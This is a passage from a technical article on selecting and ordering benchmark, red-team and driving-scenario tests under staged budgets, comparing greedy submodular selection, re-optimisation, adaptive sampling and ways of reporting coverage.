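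Smola broke the tie in favour of a subject that predicts the others well, and the entropy rule then reached 0.860 with one subject and 0.913 with five. The two experiments divided the models differently, but their results for facility location agree to within 0.001. A poor first subject therefore cost about 0.33 in R² at a budget of one, and only about 0.02 by a budget of five. (The same tie misled Smola at first. An earlier version of his paper recommended a third rule, based on mutual information, because it seemed to beat entropy on small budgets. He withdrew the recommendation after finding that rounding error had decided entropy's first pick.)

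A suitable objective also matters more than the freedom to choose a new set for every budget. Smola tested a method that looks for benchmarks that span the main dimensions of the scores. It chooses a new set at each budget, so its sets need not be nested. In 32 comparisons across eleven tables, its predictions were never significantly better than those of the fixed order from greedy facility location, and they were significantly worse in 17. On MMLU, for example, it reached 0.907 with five subjects, compared with 0.919 for the fixed order.

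### When benchmarks differ in size

An order that ignores the size of each test, meaning its number of questions, can lose far more. MMLU's subjects have between 100 and 1,534 questions, for a total of 14,042. A budget of 1% is 140 questions, enough for only one of the smallest subjects. With that budget, a method that weighed each subject's value against its size reached an R² of 0.836. An order that ignored size and skipped any subject that did not fit reached 0.373, while choosing at random reached 0.707.

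The order's first five subjects explain this result. Professional psychology and miscellaneous questions represent most of the other subjects, but both are too large for the budget, and so is elementary mathematics. The evaluator therefore ran one of the remaining two, college mathematics or abstract algebra, which have 100 questions each. Greedy selection had added these two only because the other three represented them poorly, and neither is the best proxy for any other subject.

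The gap of 0.46 comes from ignoring how many questions each subject has. It is little evidence about nesting, because a fixed order can take question counts into account. The simplest such order runs the subjects with the fewest questions first, and its sets are nested at every budget. Smola compared it with the method that accounts for question counts but makes a separate selection for each budget, at seven budgets from 1% to 20% of MMLU's questions. The R² values never differed by more than 0.008, and the simple order was slightly better at three of the seven budgets. On this table, an evaluator could have committed to a fixed order from the start with almost no loss in R².

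That would not work everywhere. Setting up a benchmark takes effort even if it has few questions. When Smola added a fixed charge per benchmark, equal to the median running cost, cheapest-first fell behind by up to 0.02 on MMLU and 0.19 on MTEB. The number of questions can also be a poor guide to running cost. In HELM Lite, a collection of benchmarks from Stanford University, the number of questions has a rank correlation of only 0.14 with the amount of text a model has to process.

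### Choosing prompts instead of benchmarks

Yao and colleagues chose individual prompts, using the 35 benchmarks and 18 models described earlier. They estimated a model's score on each benchmark from its average on the chosen prompts, then averaged these estimates across benchmarks. They also calculated separate scores for five capabilities: tool use, coding, instruction following, knowledge and mathematics. The separate scores are important because an overestimate in coding can cancel an underestimate in mathematics and make the overall score look accurate.

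The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true score, for prompts chosen by facility location and for prompts chosen at random.

| Prompts | Capability error, chosen | Capability error, random | Overall error, chosen | Overall error, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 14.1% | 21.3% | 5.0% | 8.4% |
| 120 | 13.9% | 17.9% | 5.9% | 9.1% |
| 160 | 12.7% | 17.5% | 5.5% | 8.3% |
| 200 | 11.3% | 17.4% | 5.3% | 7.9% |

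By both measures, 80 chosen prompts gave more accurate scores than 200 random ones. The capability errors are still large, as expected with only 80 prompts for 35 benchmarks, or just over two per benchmark.

These are errors for sets chosen separately at each budget. As explained earlier, the objective changes too, because Yao and colleagues keep fewer similarities for each prompt at larger budgets. The number they keep is

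$$t = \left\lceil \alpha \, \frac{N}{n} \right\rceil$$

where N is the size of the pool, n is the budget and α is a setting that they tune on past results. The fraction N/n is the number of prompts that each chosen prompt would represent if they shared the pool equally. It is about 770 when the budget is 80, and about 310 when it is 200. If α is too small, almost every candidate looks equally good and the order becomes largely arbitrary.

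A prompt that represents 770 others well may be a poor choice when each prompt needs to represent only 310. Yao and colleagues do not report how much the sets of 80 and 200 overlap, or how accurate a set of 200 would be if it had to include the 80.

Suppose a team kept its 80 prompts and the next 120 did not improve its estimates at all. By their figures, its capability error would stay at 14.1% instead of falling to 11.3%. An error of 14.1% is still better than the 17.4% for 200 random prompts. A team that expects to reach 200 prompts can also choose all 200 first, using the similarities for that budget, and then use the similarities for a budget of 80 to decide which of them to run first.

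The same objective can produce a single order when the similarities are fixed. Yao and colleagues ranked their 35 benchmarks by greedy selection, using only the prompt text. MMLU came first, followed by BFCL, which tests the use of software tools. Near-duplicates of earlier choices came late. MMLU-Pro was 25th, although it is the second-largest benchmark in the collection, and the 2024 edition of the AIME mathematics competition was 34th because the 2025 edition had already been chosen eighth. An evaluator can stop anywhere in this list, but nobody has compared its first n benchmarks with the best n.

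Better coverage of the pool does not always lead to a better decision. In *Submodular Evaluation Subset Selection in Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Nian, Peng and colleagues (2026) chose small sets of questions to guide a program that rewrites the instructions given to a language model. One of their methods maximises facility location with fixed similarities, so its larger sets contain its smaller ones, apart from ties. The larger sets led to worse instructions on all three benchmarks, with accuracy falling from 91.9% to 89.9% on GSM8K, from 73.2% to 70.3% on MATH and from 32.3% to 29.8% on GPQA Diamond.

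The best method also changed with the budget. On average, a version of facility location that gave more weight to difficult questions did best with small sets, and a method called Anchor Points did best with large ones. Nian and colleagues tested only one optimisation program with one pair of models, and some of the differences are only a few questions. But their results suggest checking whether a selection method suits the decision being made before worrying whether its sets are nested.

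### Larger sources of error

The table compares the loss from a fixed order with other effects that Smola measured. The second row also uses the results of Yao and colleagues for the entropy rule.

| Comparison | Scores | Difference in R² |
|---|---|---|
| Best three benchmarks or the first three in the greedy order | All four tables | At most about 0.025, if the correlations are accurate |
| Good or poor first subject, after five subjects | MMLU | About 0.02 |
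| Greedy order or random choice, one benchmark | MTEB | 0.16 |
| Greedy order or random choice, five benchmarks | MTEB | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Familiar or unfamiliar developers, five benchmarks | MTEB | 0.15 |
| Considering or ignoring cost, 1% of questions | MMLU | 0.46 |
| Expected or actual accuracy, five benchmarks | BenchPress | 0.84 |

The last row shows how wrong estimates based on noisy correlations can be. BenchPress has only 83 models and two thirds of its scores are missing, so pairs of benchmarks have few models in common. If the estimated correlations had been right, five benchmarks chosen for explained variance would have given an R² of 0.756. The actual figure was −0.085, slightly worse than guessing the averages. No selection method was significantly better than random choice on this table at any budget. With data like this, an evaluator can find the set that appears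 best for each budget, and see that the sets are not nested, but still learn nothing about which tests to run.

The amount of past results matters in other tables too. When Smola used only a tenth of the models in MERGED to choose five benchmarks and make the predictions, the R² of facility location fell from 0.614 to 0.137, about the same as for random choice. On the much larger MMLU table, the same reduction made almost no difference. An evaluator with few past results may do better to measure the similarity of prompts from their text. Yao and colleagues compared the two approaches on their 18 models. At a budget of 80 prompts, the overall error was 14.1% with similarities based on past answers and 5.0% with similarities based on text.

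New models create a different problem because the relationships between benchmarks can change. In one test on HELM Lite, Smola used 30 older models to choose five benchmarks and predict the scores of 61 newer models. Facility location reached an R² of 0.718, but part of that came from predicting the overall difference between the older and newer models. When he measured errors against the newer models' own averages, R² fell to 0.371. That was 0.311 lower than when he split the same models at random, and every other method lost a similar amount.

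Some critics doubt that careful selection is worth the effort. According to Smola's summary of Zhang, Dorner and Hardt's *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (2025), random questions combined with a regression beat most methods that choose individual questions using models' confidence or item response theory, which estimates each question's difficulty from past answers. Those methods also did worse when new models outperformed the old ones. Smola's own results favour selection more, at least for whole benchmarks. On one collection of 62 benchmarks, a cost-aware choice of whole benchmarks predicted scores better than the same number of random questions once the budget reached 800 questions per model.

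Random choice is still a reasonable option for staged testing, because a shuffled list can grow without any loss from nesting. It falls behind mainly at very small budgets. On MTEB, facility location beat random choice by 0.157 in R² with one benchmark, by 0.023 with five and by 0.042 with ten. On MMLU, the leads were 0.109, 0.029 and 0.034 for the same numbers of benchmarks. An evaluator could therefore choose the first few benchmarks carefully and add the rest at random, and would probably lose little on tables like these.

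### Choosing a whole set of driving scenarios

Researchers who test autonomous vehicles have gone furthest in choosing a separate set for each budget. In *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied how to estimate how often a vehicle would crash using only 5, 10 or 20 scenarios. In each scenario, another car moves into the lane ahead. Two numbers describe each scenario: the distance between the cars and how quickly it is changing.

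Their estimate of the crash rate is a weighted sum:

$$\hat{\mu} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, P(\text{crash} \mid x_i)$$

The weight w_i is the share of such manoeuvres in ordinary traffic that resemble scenario x_i more than any other chosen scenario. Since the tester does not know in advance how the vehicle will behave, four simulated drivers, from cautious to aggressive, represent it. For each n, a computer runs a separate search, adjusting all n scenarios together to minimise the largest error for any of these drivers.

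With five scenarios, the average error was 1.11 crashes per thousand manoeuvres, compared with 3.74 for scenarios spread evenly over the possible distances and speeds. With 20 scenarios, the errors were 0.85 and 1.71. *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024), by the same six researchers, replaced the simple measure of resemblance with one that a neural network learns. For a vehicle that crashes in about three of every thousand manoeuvres, the average errors as a share of the true crash rate were as follows.

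| Scenarios | Evenly spread | Earlier method | Learned similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 113% | 38% | 24% |
| 10 | 97% | 36% | 20% |
| 20 | 59% | 28% | 13% |

The second paper argues that methods which add scenarios one at a time can miss information about the whole space of scenarios. This is the nesting problem, but neither study measures it, because neither includes a set of 20 built by extending the set of 5. The gains could come mostly from the simulated drivers and the weights, which a tester could also use with a fixed order. A tester who extends a set should recalculate all the weights, because each original scenario then represents a smaller share of traffic.

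### Checking a pool of red-team prompts

None of these studies measures how much a fixed order loses on red-team prompts, which people write to provoke harmful or unwanted behaviour. The results for ordinary benchmarks may not carry over. Scores on those benchmarks often have only a few underlying dimensions, so many different sets of tests do almost equally well, but failures on red-team prompts may be more varied. If many prompts overlap in the way tests A, B and C do, the loss could be closer to the 17% in that example.

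An evaluator can measure the loss on a small pool with a few lines of Python:

```python
from itertools import combinations

def value(S, w):
    return sum(max(row[j] for j in S) for row in w)

def check(w, max_n):
    tests, order = range(len(w[0])), []
    for n in range(1, max_n + 1):
        rest = [t for t in tests if t not in order]
        order.append(max(rest, key=lambda t: value(order + [t], w)))
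        best = max(value(S, w) for S in combinations(tests, n))
        print(n, order, f"{1 - value(order, w) / best:.1%}")
```

The table `w` has a row for each behaviour and a column for each prompt. An entry is 1 if the prompt has produced the behaviour in earlier systems and 0 otherwise. For a pool of benchmarks, the entries can be similarities instead. For each budget, the program prints the greedy order so far and its regret. With the six behaviours and three tests from the first section, the regrets are 0%, 16.7% and 0%.

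The program tries every set, so it suits small pools and budgets. With 57 tests there are 29,260 sets of three, 395,010 sets of four and about 4.2 million sets of five. For a larger pool, the evaluator can run the program on several random samples of about 40 prompts, but the loss in a sample may differ from that in the full pool.

The second step is to check whether the loss is real or an artefact of noisy data. The evaluator randomly divides the earlier systems into two halves and builds a table from each. The evaluator uses the first table to find the greedy order and the best set for each budget, and the second to score both, along with a shuffled order. Repeating this with perhaps 20 random divisions shows whether the best sets still beat the greedy order on systems not used to choose them. If they don't, the greedy order is good enough. If they do at a budget where testing might stop,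 it is worth comparing the nested plans from the previous section. If the shuffled order does as well as the other two, the past results are too sparse or too noisy to guide the choice.

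## Extending, re-optimising or adapting between stages

An evaluator who gets more money can *extend* the test set, keeping the tests already run and adding the best new ones, or *re-optimise* it, choosing the whole set afresh. If the system has not changed, extending is always at least as good, because the earlier results still count. If a new version of the system has invalidated those results, re-optimising takes no more runs than extending, and its main drawback is that the old and new versions become harder to compare. Either way, the evaluator can also use early results to decide what to run next, which helps most when the budget is small and failures are concentrated in a few places.

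### What earlier results are worth

In the example with six behaviours, suppose the evaluator has run test A and then receives money for one more test. The best pair is B and C, but the evaluator can't afford both, and adding either one to A reaches five behaviours instead of six. If the money covers two more tests, the evaluator can run both B and C, but will have run three tests instead of two.

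Let R be the set of tests already run, r their number, and m the number of further tests that the new money covers. The best extension is worth

$$E(m) = \max_{|T| \leq m} f(R \cup T)$$

and, as long as extra tests never lower the score,

$$\mathrm{OPT}(m) \;\leq\; E(m) \;\leq\; \mathrm{OPT}(r+m).$$

The first inequality holds because any m new tests are worth at least as much alongside R as they are alone, so discarding R gains nothing. The second holds because an extension is one of the possible sets of r + m tests. The difference between OPT(r + m) and E(m) is the regret from the first stage, which is one behaviour in the example. The evaluator can reduce it only by running more tests, which means a longer extension. Calculating the best fresh set still helps show how the next evaluation should begin.

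Extending is the original selection problem with a different starting point. The gain from a set of additions is submodular whenever f is, so greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the largest possible gain. The guarantee for the whole set is better because the set keeps the value of R. If R has 80% of the value of the best extended set, the greedily extended set has at least 92%.

The best extensions need not be nested either. In the example with twelve behaviours, test A covers five. The best single addition is E, which brings the total to nine, but the best three are B, C and D, which bring it to twelve. Any three additions that include E reach at most eleven. A team that expects several more stages should therefore choose each one with the later budgets in mind.

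If a test gives different results on different runs, it may also be worth running a second time. The evaluator can treat the second run as a separate test in the pool and compare it with the other possible additions.

### When a new version makes the results void

After a change of model, the evaluator may have to run every test again. In that case, a new set of n tests takes as many runs as a set of n that includes the old ones. For example, suppose a team used A and E, the best pair for the twelve behaviours, on the old version and can run three tests on the new one. It will need three runs whether or not it keeps A and E.

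| Plan | Runs | Behaviours covered on the new version | Tests that both versions have run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep A and E, add D | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Choose afresh: B, C and D | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| B, C and D, plus A | 4 | 12 | 1 |
| All five tests | 5 | 12 | 2 |
| B, C and D on both versions | 6 | 12 | 3 |

Choosing the tests again from scratch covers two more behaviours but leaves no test in common. Keeping only one of the old tests doesn't work as a compromise here, because any three tests that include A or E cover at most ten behaviours. Two extra runs would give the team full coverage and the same shared tests. The last plan is possible only while the team still has access to the old version.

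A common core matters because, without one, a change in the score may come from the tests instead of the system. Common tests also make the comparison more precise, even when the alternative is two random samples from the same pool. Let σ² be the variance of the results for each version, and ρ the correlation between the two versions' results on the same test. The variance of the estimated difference, with n tests for each version, is

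$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n} \text{ with common tests} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{2\sigma^2}{n} \text{ with separate samples.}$$

If ρ is 0.75, 25 common tests give as precise a comparison as 100 separate tests for each version.

Small differences between versions may still be noise. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Chowdhury, 2026) cites a finding by Bjarnason and colleagues that single-run scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, varied by 2 to 6 points depending on the run, even with the setting meant to minimise randomness in the model's output. This variation also helps an evaluator judge whether a minor update has invalidated earlier results. The evaluator can rerun a few of the old tests, and if the results differ no more than two runs of the same version would, it is reasonable to keep the old results and extend.

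### A procedure for deciding

1. Decide which earlier results still apply. If they all do, extend the set and skip the remaining steps.
2. Choose the old tests that would make a useful common core. Find the best set that contains them, and record its value.
3. Find the best fresh set for the same budget. If the pool is too large to search, calculate an upper limit on its value.
4. Subtract the first value from the second. If the gap is small, keep the core.
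5. Check whether the gap persists on results that were not part of either selection.
6. Work out what it would cost to restore the comparison, either by running the new tests on the old version or by adding some old tests to the new set. Include the work of setting up unfamiliar tests. Re-optimise if the gap is worth more than this.

For a submodular score, step 3 can use the upper limit from the section on test orders. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) points out that this limit holds for any starting set, so the evaluator can calculate it from several sets and use the lowest result. In the example, the limit calculated from A and E is twelve behaviours, and the set that keeps A and E covers ten, so re-optimising can add at most two more.

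Step 5 matters most when past results are sparse. Smola's repeated selections from the MERGED table typically shared only one benchmark in five but predicted about equally well. A team that re-optimised on similar data could therefore replace four fifths of its suite without improving its predictions.

The case for re-optimising is stronger when the pool of tests or the systems have changed. New tests may cover abilities that older models lacked, or every recent system may pass some of the old tests, leaving those tests useful mainly for detecting regressions. Relationships between benchmarks can also change, as Smola found on HELM Lite.

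### Replacing a few tests at a time

A team can also replace only part of its suite at each update. *The Cost of Consistency* (2024) studies this compromise for a pool that grows by one item at a time. The selected set can hold at most k items, and only a fixed number of items can be added to it after each arrival, however large k is. In a test suite, such a limit would keep most of the tests the same from one version to the next.

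Rerunning greedy selection after each arrival can break the limit. According to *A Sharp Barrier of Consistent Submodular Maximization* (Fu, Zhang and Tao, 2026), a single new item can change a number of greedy choices proportional to k. This can happen because one new test may duplicate many old ones. Suppose twenty tests each reach a different behaviour, and a suite contains ten of them with room for one more. If a new, long scenario reaches exactly the ten behaviours the suite already covers, adding it gains nothing. Combining it with the other ten tests would cover all twenty behaviours, but the team would have to replace every test it has.

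Choosing partly at random gives some protection. If the team had drawn its ten tests at random, the scenario would duplicate only five of them on average, and adding it would bring coverage to fifteen. Fu and colleagues' method for submodular scores keeps the first few tests in the greedy order and fills the remaining places at random from the next stretch of the order. In their illustration, a set of four contains the first two greedy choices and two of the next four. From time to time the method draws a new set and moves to it gradually.

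Fu and colleagues prove that this method can guarantee an average of almost 59% of the best value available at any time, and that no fast method with such a limit on changes can guarantee more. For coverage, a different method can guarantee as close to 63% as one likes, which is the most a fast method can guarantee even with unlimited changes. The same applies to the facility location objective, because it is a form of weighted coverage in which a better proxy for an item "covers" a higher level of similarity to it. So for the scores that evaluators use most, replacing tests gradually does not weaken the guarantee that a fast method can offer. With unlimited computing time, the guarantees under a limit on changes are 67% for submodular scores in general and 75% for coverage.

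### Fixing the rule while the set changes

Re-optimising also lets a developer cheat. After seeing the first results, the developer could choose a second set on which the new version looks good, and defend it as an improvement in coverage. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns that experiments on AI systems allow the same practices that inflated false positives in research on people, such as stopping when the results look favourable, switching outcomes and reporting selectively. It proposes that researchers commit in advance to the models, settings and exact prompts, disclose any pilot tests, and separate planned analyses from exploratory ones.

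This is a reason to fix the selection rule in advance, though the tests themselves can still change. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) takes a similar approach with models ("p-hacking" means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result). The researchers first tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models. On March 25, 2026, they registered their final protocol, along with a rule for which future models would be eligible. Six eligible models came out later. The first, Grok 4.20, was the planned test, and the other five were exploratory follow-ups. Because these models did not exist when the protocol was registered, the researchers could not have adjusted it to suit their results.

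A rule for re-optimising a test suite would specify the pool, the score, the past results used, the budget, the size of the common core and a way to break ties, so that anyone could repeat the calculation and get the same set. The rule may use first-stage results if it states in advance how. But it offers little protection if the developer can add tests to the pool or redefine the behaviours after seeing results, so the pool and the behaviour definitions need a cut-off date too.

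### Learning where the failures are

The discussion so far assumes that the evaluator knows the value of every set of tests before running any. An evaluator looking for failures usually doesn't know where they are, and each result helps show where to look next.

*Thompson sampling*, which dates from 1933, balances exploring unfamiliar scenarios against returning to those that have already failed. The evaluator keeps a probability distribution over each scenario's failure rate. Before any trials, every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After s failures and t passes, the distribution is Beta(1 + s, 1 + t), which narrows around the observed rate as trials accumulate. To choose the next trial, the evaluator draws one random value from each scenario's distribution and runs the scenario with the highest draw.

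Suppose one scenario has failed three of its four trials and another has never been run. Their average draws are 0.67 and 0.5, and the untested scenario has the higher draw a third of the time. A scenario that has passed all eight of its trials has an average draw of 0.1, and its draw would exceed the untested scenario's one time in ten. The evaluator therefore tries unfamiliar scenarios fairly often and rarely reruns those that keep passing, but never rules them out.

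Maji and Chowdhury tested this approach on 70 scenarios from the airline section of τ-bench, where an AI agent helps a simulated customer book, change or cancel flights. They gave each scenario an impact score from 1, for a request that only looks up information, to 5, for one involving an irreversible action. To weight failures by impact, they multiplied each scenario's random draw by its score before comparing scenarios. In one version, a statistical model also predicted each scenario's failure rate from features known in advance, such as whether it involved a payment. This prediction had the same weight as two trials.

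They replayed 824 recorded trials in 30 random orders to see which failures each policy would have found. The table shows the total impact of those failures, as a percentage of what an oracle with every result in advance could have achieved. One of the two simple rules usually runs the scenario with the highest observed failure rate, and the other usually runs the one with the highest failure rate times impact. Both choose at random one time in ten.

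| Trials | Uniform | Failure rate | Failure rate × impact | Thompson sampling | Thompson sampling with features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24.9% | 66.5% | 82.1% | 81.8% | 86.1% |
| 100 | 26.4% | 76.0% | 81.3% | 77.7% | 79.7% |
| 300 | 37.0% | 70.4% | 82.5% | 90.3% | 90.1% |
| 700 | 81.2% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

The best policy depends on the budget. Knowing the features helped only up to 100 trials, because after that the scenarios' own results were more informative. At 300 and 500 trials, Thompson sampling clearly beat the simple rule based on failure rate and impact, but at 100 trials the two did about equally well. By 700 trials, all four adaptive policies had found nearly everything. Their lead over uniform allocation had shrunk from as much as 61 points to about 18, and it would disappear at 824 trials, when every policy has used every trial.

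Uniform allocation did badly partly because it spent about a third of its trials on the 24 of 70 scenarios that never failed. Thompson sampling with features spent only 3% of its trials on them at a budget of 50. Differences in impact scores account for much of the remaining gap. According to the study's cost figures, Thompson sampling with features found about 44 failures in 50 trials, twice as many as uniform allocation, and their average impact was nearly 5, compared with 2.9 for uniform allocation. An evaluator who can rank scenarios by impact beforehand could therefore get most of the benefit from the simple rule.

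### What the evaluator counts as a discovery

Maji and Chowdhury's score is a sum over trials, so its best sets are nested, and the adaptive policies fall short only because they don't know the results in advance. The study therefore measures the value of learning and offers no evidence about how much an evaluator loses by committing to early tests.

Counting distinct failures could change the comparison. With 50 trials, uniform allocation ran 50 different scenarios once each, so its failures came from about 22 different scenarios. The adaptive policies could repeat a scenario, and some scenarios had as many as 17 recorded trials, so the 44 failures these policies found might have come from only a handful of scenarios. An evaluator who wanted a list of every scenario that can fail might have learned more from uniform allocation. Maji and Chowdhury caution that finding more failures does not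 necessarily mean finding more varied ones.

If each failing scenario counts once, the evaluator can stop running a scenario as soon as it fails. The best sets are still nested if every scenario exposes a different weakness, but they may not be if the evaluator counts weaknesses and several scenarios expose the same one. *ProbeLLM* (2026) scores a search on finding many distinct *failure modes*, or recurring patterns of error, and collecting enough examples of each. A second example of a mode therefore still has some value, but the fiftieth should have very little.

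The replay has other limits. All the trials came from one agent based on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and about 42% of the trials failed. A stronger agent would fail less often, so its early trials would provide less information about where to find failures. The failure rate among trials chosen this way also overstates the system's overall failure rate, and a scenario with few trials may still be unsafe because it has hardly been tested.

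### Prompts that have not failed yet

A second study shows that early results can still help when failures are rare. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, five times each on two small language models. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 95% chance of passing all five runs, whereas 150 runs would have a 78% chance of exposing at least one failure.

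They then trained a program on the first-stage results to predict failures from the text of a prompt. The program ranked the prompts that had not failed in five runs, and 150 separate runs of each prompt showed which of them could fail.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses that failed | 7.5% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with no failure in 5 runs | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, prompts that failed at least once in 150 runs | 790 | 214 |
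| Share of those found in the top-ranked 10% | 25.4% | 18.7% |

A random 10% of the prompts would have contained about 10% of the hidden failures, so the ranking found 1.9 to 2.5 times as many. This advantage is much smaller than in the airline study, but it was achieved among prompts with identical records. The absolute figures are less certain than they appear in the table, because the automated judge agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample of responses.

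Broadwater and Broadwater count each failing prompt once, however often it fails, but they do not ask whether different prompts expose the same weakness. For Qwen, simply ranking prompts by their similarity to those that had already failed was 2.4 times as good as chance, almost as good as their predictions. Some of the hidden failures may therefore have been new examples of known problems. An evaluator looking for new kinds of failure could use the same predictions but give less credit to prompts that closely resemble earlier failures.

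### When greedy adaptation has a guarantee

Golovin and Krause extended the idea of diminishing returns to choices that depend on earlier results. Let ψ be the results so far, and Δ(v | ψ) the expected gain from running test v next, given those results. A score is *adaptive submodular* if

$$\Delta(v \mid \psi) \;\geq\; \Delta(v \mid \psi')$$

whenever ψ′ contains all the results in ψ and possibly more. In other words, the expected gain from a test never rises as results come in. If this holds, and no test has a negative expected gain, the evaluator can run whichever test has the highest expected gain, update the expectations and repeat. On average this achieves at least 63% of the value of the best possible adaptive plan.

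In one of Golovin and Krause's examples, sensors sometimes break, so the planner installs one, sees whether it works and then decides where to put the next. Tests that sometimes crash before producing a result present the same problem. If test B crashes, the behaviours it would have covered are still uncovered, and the evaluator can choose another test that reaches them. The condition holds if crashes are independent and the score is coverage.

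The condition does not hold when one failure makes others more likely. In Thompson sampling, a scenario that has never been run has an expected failure rate of 1/2. If its first trial fails, the expected rate for the second rises to 2/3, so the second trial becomes more valuable. The 63% guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the airline scenarios, although adaptive policies did well on them.

Greedy adaptation can even do worse than ignoring the results. *Adaptive Greedy versus Non-adaptive Greedy for Influence Maximization* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2019) constructs networks where greedy adaptation reaches only about 63% as many people as greedy selection without feedback. These networks have two overlapping groups of possible seeds, one of which is better in the long run. A minor result from the first seed makes a member of the worse group look slightly more attractive, and after picking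 that person the method continues with the rest of that group. This 63% is the worst case, but for some models of how influence spreads there is no limit to how much better greedy adaptation can be. The paper also offers a more cautious version that never does worse than greedy selection without feedback.

### How much adapting can gain

The *adaptivity gap* is the value of the best adaptive plan divided by the value of the best fixed set. According to *Adaptivity Gaps for Influence Maximization* (De Azevedo and Hennebelle, 2026), the gap is at most 1.58 if the score is submodular and the tests' outcomes are independent, so the best fixed set has at least 63% of the best adaptive value. In a social network the outcomes are not independent, because cascades from different people may travel along the same links. The paper proves that the gap can then be as large as 2.618, and that it never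 exceeds 2 in networks without loops. Nobody knows whether any fixed limit applies to all networks.

Gains in realistic networks are much smaller. Dhamal (2018), in *Effectiveness of Diffusing Information through a Social Network in Multiple Phases*, simulated campaigns on a network of about 15,000 people. Choosing 200 seeds at once reached 2,389 people on average. Choosing 67 first, seeing whom they reached and then choosing the other 133 raised this to 2,478, a gain of 3.7%. The gain was 5.0% with three phases, 5.7% with five and still only about 6% with ten. On a Facebook network with 50 seeds, the gain was 5.4% with two phases and 6.7% with four.

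Dhamal found that the first phase should usually be the smallest. The best division was about 1:2 for two phases and 1:2:3 for three, with each phase reaching about the same number of new people. The most influential people come first, so a few of them reveal much about how the campaign is spreading. A similar division might suit an evaluator whose first tests are much more informative than later ones. There is probably little reason to use more than three stages of analysis.

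Dhamal also gives an example where adapting does not make up for a poor first choice. Persons A and B each have a 50% chance of persuading C, and C always persuades D and E. The best single seed is C, who reaches three people including C. After starting with C, a second seed can add at most one more person, for a total of four. Choosing A and B together reaches 4.25 people on average, so the best single seed is not in the best pair.

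To get the best average result, the planner makes the first choice with the second in mind, then makes the second after seeing who has adopted. If the planner starts with A and A persuades C, four people have adopted, and choosing B makes five. If A does not persuade C, choosing C brings the total to four. The average is 4.5, compared with 4.25 for the best fixed pair and 4 for starting with C.

Adapting can gain far more when the aim is to locate a boundary. Suppose an evaluator has tests at 1,000 levels of difficulty, and a system passes every test below some unknown level and fails every test at or above it. To find the boundary, the evaluator must usually test the level on each side of it. Golovin and Krause show that any fixed order takes at least 125 tests on average. An evaluator who starts in the middle and halves the range after each result needs only about ten. The advantage would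 be smaller if the system sometimes failed easy tests or passed hard ones.

### When the first stage makes new tests possible

An early stage can be valuable because it makes better choices available, regardless of what the evaluator learns from it. *Adaptive seeding* uses this idea in marketing campaigns that can at first approach only a limited group, such as a company's existing customers. Most of these people have little influence, but many have friends with more. As *Locally Adaptive Optimization* (2015) describes it, the company spends part of its budget on the people it can reach, waits for their friends to become reachable, and spends the rest on the most influential friends.

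Horel and Singer (2015), in *Scalable Methods for Adaptively Seeding a Social Network*, tested this on Facebook posts. In their data, one post by the charity Kiva had attracted 978 users, who had 131,334 friends between them. They measured influence by counting the friends of each person chosen. With a budget of about 100 people, adaptive seeding achieved at least ten times as much influence as choosing the best people from the original group. This assumed that every friend would agree to take part, but adaptive seeding still achieved more when each friend had only a 1% chance of joining. The gain was much smaller in an artificial network where friends were no better connected than the people who invited them.

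The score in this study is a simple sum, and nearly all of the gain comes from access to better candidates. Something similar can happen in testing when a failure suggests new tests, such as variations on the prompt that caused it or longer scenarios built around the same weakness. These tests are not in the initial pool, so no fixed order can include them. An evaluator who expects to write such tests should keep part of the budget for them, and should choose some first-stage tests for the new tests they might suggest as well as for what they cover.

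## Reporting coverage when tests were added in stages

By the end of an evaluation, the evaluator may have extended the test set, re-optimised it after an update and written a few new tests. The published result is often a single percentage, such as 83% of the listed behaviours covered. A reader can't interpret that number without knowing which behaviours were listed, what counted as covering one, and which tests the evaluator ran.

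### What a coverage figure depends on

The same tests can have very different coverage figures, all correct, depending on the counting rule. Suppose an evaluator uses two tests, at 0.25 and 0.75, to represent the five points on the road described in the first section. If a point counts only when the evaluator tests it directly, coverage is 2 of 5, or 40%. If it counts when a test lies within 0.25 of it, coverage is 100%. The facility location objective, which gives partial credit for similarity, is 4.25 out of 5, or 85%.

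"Reaching" a behaviour is also ambiguous. It can mean that the test has produced the behaviour in earlier systems, or that the new system showed it. Under the second meaning, a safer system gets a lower coverage figure, because it shows fewer of the listed failures. The first meaning is better for describing a set of tests.

The list of behaviours can also change between stages. Suppose the tests cover 5 of 6 behaviours, and after an incident the evaluator adds two behaviours to the list and one test that reaches one of them. Coverage falls from 83% to 75% (6 of 8), although the evaluator has tested more. Deleting a behaviour that no test reaches raises coverage without any new testing. Reporting coverage of both the original list (still 5 of 6) and the current one addresses these problems.

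### Two figures that move apart

In the example with six behaviours, suppose the evaluator runs A, then B, then C.

| | A | A and B | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours covered | 4 of 6 (67%) | 5 of 6 (83%) | 6 of 6 (100%) |
| Most that any set of this size covers | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Share of the best possible | 100% | 83% | 100% |

When the evaluator adds B, coverage rises from 67% to 83%, but coverage as a share of the best possible for the budget falls from 100% to 83%. The two figures match at a budget of two only because the best pair covers the whole list. Reporting only the share would make the second stage look like a setback, while reporting only coverage would hide that two other tests could have covered everything.

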